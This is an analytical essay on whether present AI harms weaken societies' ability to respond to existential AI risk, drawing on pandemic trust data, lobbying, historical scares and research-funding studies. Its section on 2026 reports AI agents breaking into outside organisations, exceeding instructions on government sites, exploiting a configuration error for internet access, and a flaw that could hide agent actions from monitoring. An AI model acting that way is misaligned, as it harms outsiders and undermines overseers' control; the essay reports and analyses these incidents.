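Studies of voting show what people want from government, while the Covid pandemic provides some evidence of how well societies respond to danger. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared infection rates in 177 countries up to September 2021. The study adjusted the rates for conditions that governments could not easily change, including altitude, income and the seasons, then tested whether 28 other factors, from hospital beds to corruption, could help explain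 the remaining differences.

Countries where more people trusted the government, or said that "most people can be trusted", had fewer infections. If trust caused the difference, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have reduced infections by about 40 per cent (plausible range 24 to 51 per cent), and doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13 per cent. In the richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, both kinds of trust were also associated with higher vaccination rates.

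Expert-designed scores of countries' pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infections. Counting safety institutes and emergency plans may likewise be a poor way to measure a society's capacity to respond to AI.

The result about trust is only a correlation. Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, so the correlation may reflect something else, such as inequality or corruption, which were both higher in countries where people trusted each other less. The study also compares countries that already differed in trust when the pandemic began, so it doesn't show what happens when a shock reduces trust within a country. Taking trust into account still left about 61 per cent of the variation in infections unexplained.

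The study also doesn't support the claim that inequality weakens a society's response. *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022), a statement from IHME, the health research institute behind much of the data, reports that income inequality had no significant relationship with infection rates. If inequality weakened the response by reducing trust, it should have raised infections too, though perhaps too slightly for the researchers to detect.

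Since halting an AI project doesn't depend on the public in the way that controlling a pandemic does, the evidence about trust is more relevant to (1c). People who don't trust strangers may find it harder to strike or refuse orders together to prevent a permanent seizure of power.

### Money on both sides

A society where most people trust each other could still fail to act if a few companies could block its laws. AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on American politics, but they don't all want the same policies. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports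 candidates who want stronger safeguards.

This kind of spending can affect a law without changing any election result. A legislator who has seen a fund spend millions against a colleague may quietly drop a bill that would provoke the fund. Anthropic's spending on the other side could protect such a legislator, but it makes regulation depend on the support of a company it is supposed to restrain. If Anthropic changed its mind or ran out of money, the safeguards might lose much of their backing even though the danger was the same.

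Corporate opposition may have delayed and weakened AI safety rules in California, but it did not prevent them. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta had opposed it. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that Anthropic supported. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It is hard to know how much of the delay was due to lobbying, because Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, including that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

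In July 2025, the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Several large technology companies had wanted a limit on state laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the Senate vote did not settle who could make the rules.

The vote suggests that AI regulation had not yet become a simple contest between Republicans and Democrats, in which bills fail because of who proposed them. But some senators voted as they did because they wanted strict rules, while others mainly wanted to protect states' rights and might well vote against a strict national law.

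### Could disruption help people agree?

Economic disruption could also create support for regulation. Someone who finds talk of extinction far-fetched may still want to slow AI down when their daughter can't find a first job. If 20 of 100 legislators want to stop a dangerous project because they fear extinction, and another 35 because they fear job losses, together they have a majority.

The research on robots offers some support for this. Anelli and colleagues note that the nationalist platforms that attracted people harmed by automation included proposals to tax companies that adopt robots. The same discontent that weakens established parties can therefore increase demand for limits on technology. A government could also reduce the discontent. Colantone observes that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, unlike the industries that foreign competition destroyed, so there is at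 least money to tax and share with the people automation harms.

Such a coalition might split when its votes were needed. The 35 legislators who care about jobs could settle for generous unemployment payments funded by AI companies and drop their support for stopping the project. Their supporters might want AI kept out of local offices but have no objection to a military laboratory that employs only a few hundred people, even if the laboratory were more dangerous. A nationalist who would vote for a tax on AI might vote against a treaty that allowed China to inspect American data centres. Job losses therefore seem more likely to produce support for domestic regulation than for the international agreement that (1b) may require.

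None of these studies measured whether economic disruption makes legislatures better or worse at regulating a dangerous technology. Researchers could begin to test this by comparing American state legislators' votes on AI safety bills with youth job losses in their districts. They would need to separate bills that protect jobs from bills that restrict dangerous systems, and check whether legislators from the districts with the largest losses still supported proposals from the other party.

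## Can intermediate harms make cooperation easier by acting as warnings?

The most serious objection to premise (2), the claim that intermediate harms reduce response capacity, is that these harms can act as warnings. Job losses might win a few more votes for AI regulation, and a frightening accident could win many more. A limited disaster can also show officials what they got wrong and convince a rival government that a danger is real. A society that has suffered a few moderate AI harms might therefore handle an existential danger better than one that has suffered none, and preventing those harms could be a mistake.

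### Three scares and the agreements that followed

| Scare | What governments agreed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A hotline between Washington and Moscow | 8 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A ban on nuclear tests, except underground | 9 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, on reporting nuclear accidents and on helping after them | 5 months |
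| COVID-19, an international emergency from January 2020 | The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 4 months |

During the missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate, so each leader had to decide before he knew the other's latest position. The hotline fixed that problem. American negotiators had proposed better emergency communications at disarmament talks that spring, but it is hard to explain without the crisis why the two governments acted when they did.

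The 1963 test ban treaty was only partly a result of the Cuban missile crisis. Talks had begun in 1958, after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and alarmed people around the world. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would slow China's progress towards a bomb. The crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to compromise, but they could not agree on inspections, so the treaty still allowed underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

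After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing to other countries until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. In May, Gorbachev called for an international warning system, and that summer experts took about four weeks to draft two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. They worked quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West and needed to repair the damage his government's silence had done. The conventions did not require any country to close a reactor or let in safety inspectors. Countries did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

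COVID-19 did far more damage than either of the earlier scares. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that almost 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would normally have died. Yet governments did not decide to negotiate a pandemic agreement until December 2021. They missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted the agreement in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Governments also put off the hardest question, how countries that share samples of dangerous viruses would get a share of the resulting vaccines. They left it to an annex that had to be finished before any country could sign the agreement.

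The pandemic gave governments a reason to cooperate, but it also made some of them less able to. Rich countries bought up the early vaccines, and poorer countries remembered it. Many voters also came to distrust health authorities.

The agreements reached quickly also required little sacrifice. Governments give up very little by talking on a hotline or reporting an accident, whereas developers and governments would give up a great deal by agreeing to stop training dangerous AI. All three scares ended in some kind of agreement, so they can't be used to estimate how often a scare produces none.

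### Should people let small failures happen?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give an argument that seems to favour small disasters. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and a fall that would have broken a few bones may kill her, so anyone who cares about her should refuse to give it to her.

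Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle about AI safety that starts from four premises. The first is that an AI failure will happen sooner or later, where a "failure" is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the world is expected to be. The third is that safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful by then. The fourth is that nobody should do something they expect to make things worse. Together, these premises imply that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues leave readers to decide which premise to give up.

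The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. A filter that removed an AI system's minor errors might persuade a government to put the system in charge of the power grid, in which case the argument would apply. It wouldn't apply to a law that protected unemployed people's incomes, unless the law made voters more tolerant of rapid AI progress.

An optimist could deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They add that safety depends on fallible programmers and regulators and requires precision that destruction does not. Even if safety and danger stayed roughly level, a brief lapse could be enough for disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain, because people might stop developing more powerful AI before safety fails. A safety measure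 that delayed failure by ten years would give them ten more years to agree to stop.

Another reply is to limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this would do much against the worst disasters, but they allow that some measures could be like handles fixed to a rock face, which make the climb easier and also let the climber catch herself. Paper records and spare generators that could keep hospitals running without AI might be examples.

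The argument also works only if small failures are useful warnings. The climber's first fall ends the climb, but a failure that killed 10,000 people would not end AI development unless somebody responded to it. Without a response, the larger failure could still follow. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, because the attack now falls on the town, but everyone in the village is still saved. They answer that the destruction of the village might lead the town to improve its defences.

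Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a failure that kills a million people, which makes 500,000 expected deaths, and that a smaller failure that would kill 10,000 could be prevented. If the shock of the smaller failure reduced the chance of the large one to 45 per cent, allowing it would reduce expected deaths to 460,000, including the 10,000. If it left governments weaker and raised the chance to 55 per cent, expected deaths would rise to 560,000. Allowing the small failure would save lives only if it reduced the chance of the large one by more than one percentage point.

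One percentage point is not much, which makes the argument hard to dismiss. But a small failure might not change anything. Cappelen and colleagues mention the possibility that only a serious failure would make people give up the climb for good, which would reverse their argument. They call this "somewhat naive", but admit they have no decisive reply. People can also learn from tests and near misses, so thousands of deaths are not usually the only way to learn.

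### The AI intrusions of 2026

Events in 2026 test whether less harmful incidents can act as warnings. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

In September, OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents found information that was already public and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October the company had told more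 than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

None of this came near 10,000 deaths, but it showed that AI agents could act against outsiders in ways nobody had asked for, which many people had considered a theoretical worry.

### Did the incidents cause the responses?

The incidents clearly affected what OpenAI did. It halted some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and again in September. Condon reports that the second halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed the government-website incidents on 25 September. But ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start at about 20 September, before the disclosure. OpenAI attributed the pause to a different incident, in which a research model exploited a configuration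 error to get limited access to the internet.

During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. However, the company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not checked this.

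The next response had more mixed causes. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that AI companies admit embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a company) and that companies and governments coordinate the pace of progress. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, though both promises were voluntary. The intrusions made outside scrutiny look more necessary, but Amodei was also worried that AI was beginning to speed up its own development.

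On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, based on internal controls and independent audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later set themselves deadlines to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The agents had accessed systems in much this way over the summer, so the incidents very probably influenced the companies' plans. But an accord also suited a president who preferred "self-policing", and a company that breaks it faces no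 legal penalty.

The United States and China announced their own response on 25 September, saying they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The July attack may explain the incident channel, but the two countries had already held talks on AI in 2024 and agreed that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders' September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The incident channel was still being set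 up that month.

A more basic problem with the channel is that US officials may have nothing to pass on to Beijing. Lee and Hedlin observe in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to their own government, and neither does the accord. Some states do have reporting laws, including California's SB 53, but Newsom signed that one in 2025, well before the intrusions, so it wasn't a response to them.

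The intrusions alarmed Congress but led to little new law. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September. Hawley then called at a hearing for a law making companies liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with much of his party. Some of the pressure for new laws was older. A bill that would have required developers to report dangerous capabilities reached the House on 25 June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face became known (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

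The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. But voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than rogue agents. In December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described binding rules as hard for the next Congress to pass.

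Governments adopted two binding conventions within five months of Chernobyl, whereas almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the United States had a voluntary accord and an unfinished channel to China. The comparison is a little unfair because Chernobyl did far more damage. Still, 2026 suggests that a small scare can produce promises quickly, and can lead a company to repair its own systems, without creating any new legal duties.

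### When does a harm help?

A harm can act as a warning only if people find out about it. In 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet weapons plant, and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government kept it secret for three decades, and no international convention followed. Secrecy failed after Chernobyl because Swedish detectors picked up the radiation. AI intrusions leave no radiation for other countries to detect, and the public heard about many of those in 2026 only because companies kept records and chose to publish what they found. If a more capable agent deleted the records, there might be no warning.

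People also have to know what caused the harm. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but some respected scientists found the official story plausible, and Moscow did not admit the leak until 1992. The leak did not lead countries to add inspectors to the treaty banning biological weapons. In 2026, OpenAI could trace most of the known incidents to its own agents. The exception may be an attempt to hack the Department of Education's website. The AI evaluator Transluce linked the attempt to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, but Condon notes that the company had not confirmed this.

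A useful warning should do limited damage, though it can cause great fear. The Cuban missile crisis killed very few people, but it made both leaders imagine a nuclear war in detail. COVID-19 killed millions, and governments spent the first two years dealing with the emergency before they began to negotiate about the next pandemic. An AI disaster on that scale might keep officials just as busy while AI kept improving.

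Finally, the harm must leave institutions able to work. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency had the staff and trust to bring governments together within months. The American body that tests advanced AI is in a weaker position. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the administration recently asked the body's officials to report informally to a White House office, although the body is meant to be independent. If its findings start to look political, fewer people will believe its next warning.

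Preparing before a scare seems to matter too. The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions both drew on earlier proposals. A government that starts drafting a law only after a scare may not finish in the few months when voters are paying attention.

### Harms that give no warning

Many intermediate harms fail these tests. Bales describes systemic harms as those not caused by any single agent or acute event. Youth unemployment is an example. Economists still disagree about whether AI or remote work is causing it, so it is unclear what lesson a legislature should draw.

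Damage to the epistemic environment is worse because it makes other harms harder to learn from. A flood of fake accident reports is harder to notice than an explosion, and it makes the next real accident harder to recognise. Suppose a society has a 50 per cent chance of acting on each serious warning, and receives three warnings before an existential danger arrives. It then has an 87.5 per cent chance of acting on at least one. If disinformation and distrust cut the chance for each warning to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 49 per cent, and the society would need ten warnings to do as well as before.

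Warnings work only if people have the capacity to recognise them and respond. Premise (2) is too broad, since a contained and well-documented intrusion may leave a society better prepared. The premise is much more plausible for slow harms that weaken the ability to learn, such as disinformation or the loss of independent experts.

The calculation also assumes that people take the tenth warning as seriously as the first, but disaster fatigue makes this doubtful. The first intrusion by AI agents was international news. If OpenAI tells a two-hundredth organisation about unauthorised activity, few people may notice. The company has said that it expects to pause training again as new problems appear, and those pauses could also become routine.

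People may also learn the wrong lesson from a harm that does little damage. Insulating foam had hit the space shuttle on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA's managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003, foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its seven astronauts. A contained AI intrusion can likewise be read in two ways, because it shows both that agents can escape and that a company can stop them. Someone who already thinks the fears are exaggerated can reasonably point to the second fact. In December 2026, the Associated Press described growing urgency in Congress, so there was little sign of fatigue by then, but five months is a short time.

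### When a scare makes the race worse

The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow, but it also helped speed up the arms race. Many people in Moscow concluded that the Soviet Union had given way because it had too few missiles. In 1962 it had a few dozen that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and by about 1970 it had more than the Americans had. Some of that increase was already planned, but the crisis strengthened the case for it.

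Something similar could happen with AI. An agent that breaks into a company without being asked also shows generals what it could do if ordered to. In a race model like that of Abraham and colleagues, this could raise both the expected harm from a catastrophe and the value of winning the race, so it could make cooperation either easier or harder. Condon reports that President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot".

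The United States announced new restrictions on AI chips days before Trump met Xi in November, and China threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to add stricter export controls to the year-end defence bill after a scandal over Nvidia's links to China. Binding safety rules had to wait for the new Congress, and legislators seemed to be acting faster out of fear of China than out of fear of AI.

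It may have helped that both the agents and their main victims in the best-known incidents of 2026 were American, so the US and Chinese governments had no reason to blame each other. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the break-in was an accident or an attack, and the channel for asking Washington did not yet exist.

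## Does concern about extinction crowd out concern about present harms?

If intermediate harms weaken the defence against existential dangers, people who work on either problem have a reason to help each other, but many have seen each other as rivals for attention and money. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and business leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a July 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

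Others thought the statement itself was harmful. *Big bang, low bar* reports that the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed such talk as fearmongering.

### The case for present harms first

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that researchers and the public can attend to only so many problems. A regulator busy designing rules for a future superintelligence may neglect surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers.

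Richards and colleagues accept that extinction is possible and support some research on it, but they expect plenty of warning. An AI could not do without people until it had a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, so until then it would have a reason to keep humans alive. Each major step towards such an economy would be a checkpoint at which people could intervene. But a checkpoint helps only if somebody notices it and acts, which takes response capacity. If Richards and colleagues are right about the checkpoints, it matters even more whether present harms damage that capacity.

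Richards and colleagues also claim that putting existential risk first can get in the way of work on known harms, but not the reverse. Limited attention alone can't explain this, because an engineer who spends a year testing a lending system for bias isn't spending that year learning how to control a superintelligence. The claim needs a further assumption, either that extinction is too unlikely to matter much or that work on present harms would help prevent it anyway. Richards and colleagues believe both. In support of the second, they recommend defences against AI-powered scams, which might also help against a superintelligence that tried to manipulate people. But work on present harms seems unlikely to lead anyone to study an AI system that behaved well only during tests.

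Their political argument is that present concerns can unite people who disagree about the future. A trade union and a bank that loses money to deepfake fraud could both support limits on AI without having any opinion about superintelligence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports some support for this from a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about harms close to home, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, raised concern about AI, whereas campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public action. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy, so they know the problem well but also have a stake in the answer.

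*Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, July 2025) argues more narrowly that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on urgent harms while resources are limited. It says they must eventually face the existential danger too, but have plenty of time, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research. By September 2026, Amodei was worried that AI was beginning to speed up its own development. The advice to deal with urgent harms first depends on how much time is left, so people who agreed with it in 2025 could reasonably have changed their minds since.

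Another objection would apply even if everyone agreed about timing. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argues that people who rank harms must decide what counts as a catastrophe, and that AI safety researchers have mostly left out harms to Black people. On this view, racism is already catastrophic for those who suffer it, and researchers who call it mere "bias" are judging whose suffering matters.

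### The case for working on extinction directly

Hinton's remark that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious" was one of several like it. Silva quotes another interview in which Hinton called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat to humanity than discrimination. When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

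Tegmark's reply explains why extinction would be worse than surveillance, but not why anyone should work on preventing it now. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives some reasons. AI might become able to threaten humanity before it matches human intelligence, and nobody knows when, so it is prudent to start some of the research early. Human survival may also require policies designed to protect it, rather than ones that happen to.

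Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. But the case for direct work doesn't depend on an infinite loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament's estimate of a roughly 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI this century. With eight billion people alive, that is 240 million expected deaths. If the chance were one in a million, there would be 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur on the world's roads in two or three days.

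Much of the dispute is therefore about probability, and experts disagree widely about it. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert said the biggest risk was that people would rule out a catastrophe as impossible, while another said the current approach does not lead to general AI at all.

### Attempts to reconcile them

Several researchers have argued that the two sides have less reason to disagree than they think. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that dividing the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, because the problems are connected. For instance, the rules governments make for today's AI will affect how they handle more powerful systems.

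A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" each combine several things. Researchers may disagree about how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will arrive, how certain those effects are and how extreme they would be. A dictatorship that used existing facial recognition to stay in power for centuries would be near-term in its technology but long-term in its effects, so someone who worries about it doesn't clearly belong to either camp.

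Jan Brauner and Alan Chan helped collect signatures for the 2023 statement. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they reply to the charge of distraction by arguing that present and future harms share causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. They give the example of an American health system that used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm estimated need from past spending, and it discriminated against Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. Brauner and Chan fear that a far more capable system could also pursue something other than what its designers wanted, with much worse results. Another shared cause is competition, which leads companies and governments to deploy AI without enough checks.

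Common causes don't guarantee common solutions. A hospital can fix its algorithm by measuring need properly, but that won't tell anyone how to control an AI that hides what it is doing. (Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis connects the two sides more directly, by making present harms a possible cause of existential catastrophe.)

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas thought that people could cooperate without settling these disagreements. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. The Senate's vote on state AI laws is arguably an example, since senators agreed for different reasons. But such an agreement can break down when those reasons lead people to different conclusions about a new case.

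Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher distinguished judging a risk from judging the politics around it. Someone might think the danger of extinction is real and still object when an AI company uses it to argue for rules that would hurt smaller competitors. They warned that if people kept confusing the two, society might manage neither present harms nor the risk of extinction.

### What headlines do to public concern

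*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

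The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The third experiment repeated questions from the first two.

| What people rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
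| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 were statistically significant after adjustment for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 is what a critic of extinction talk would predict, but it narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

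This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about years of news coverage, because participants gave their ratings in the same survey in which they read the headlines. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

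### Why concern is not the same as money

Survey respondents can rate both dangers highly, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. Most voters might care about biased hiring software as much as before, while the only committee that could regulate it spends the year on superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

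Concern about extinction can also increase total funding for work on AI risks. Suppose foundations spend $100 million a year on AI risks, $80 million of it on present harms. Alarm about extinction then raises the total to $150 million and cuts the share for present harms to 60 per cent. Present harms now receive $90 million, which is $10 million more than before despite the smaller share. To measure crowding out, we would need to know how much present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

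The available figures count against a sudden collapse in funding for work on AI's present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that was largely about AI's present effects. These figures don't settle whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms, because foundations plan grants months ahead and might have given even more without the competition.

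Governments have shifted their focus both toward and away from existential risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British AI summit days later, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. A House of Lords committee later said that fears about human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Brookings reports that by the Paris summit of February 2025, policymakers had moved away from focusing on existential risk.

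Companies' safety rules are better evidence for the critics. Silva observes that developers' frameworks usually require action if a model could help someone build a biological weapon or might escape control. Most don't require action over racial discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination. Still, companies may handle discrimination under other policies, and it is unclear whether they would have written stronger rules about it if nobody had worried about extinction.

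### What researchers publish

Silva also used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the total, so they grew about as fast as the conferences did. At the general conferences, which host most of the technical research, ethics fell to 4.2 per cent of papers in 2025. Safety may have crowded out some ethics work there, but ethics researchers may also have had other reasons to publish elsewhere.

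Little of the new safety research is directly about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about dangerous capabilities, deceptive AI, biological risk or controlling AI that resists its operators. Almost three-quarters were about understanding how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Some of the people who wrote these papers were no doubt thinking about extinction, and safety researchers also publish a lot outside conferences. But the growth of "safety" at conferences doesn't show that money and talent are moving from work on present harms to work on extinction.

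AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the camps fragile, because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88 per cent of the shortest paths from one to the other. But the figure was still 86 per cent when they assigned people to camps at random, so it mostly reflects the fact that a few researchers have a great many co-authors. The division is also not sharp, since about half of the authors with at least two papers in the sample had used the vocabulary of both fields.

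AI ethics and AI safety researchers also seldom mention each other's field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers and found that 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never mentioned the other field. Most of the rest mentioned it only in passing. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, most of them ethics papers, and 59 seriously tried to connect the two fields' problems. A language model sorted the papers, and some of the classifications were matters of judgement, but even a large error would leave indifference far more common than hostility.

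### What worries experts

The choice between present harms and extinction also leaves out much of what experts fear. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The table shows the five risks they expected to do the most harm within five years.

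| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

A "catastrophe" here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these are mostly intermediate harms and the percentages do not estimate the chance of extinction. The five-year limit also favours dangers that could arrive soon. The ranking means little because the averages are almost equal. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, which may have raised the scores if people tend to think their own subject is especially dangerous.

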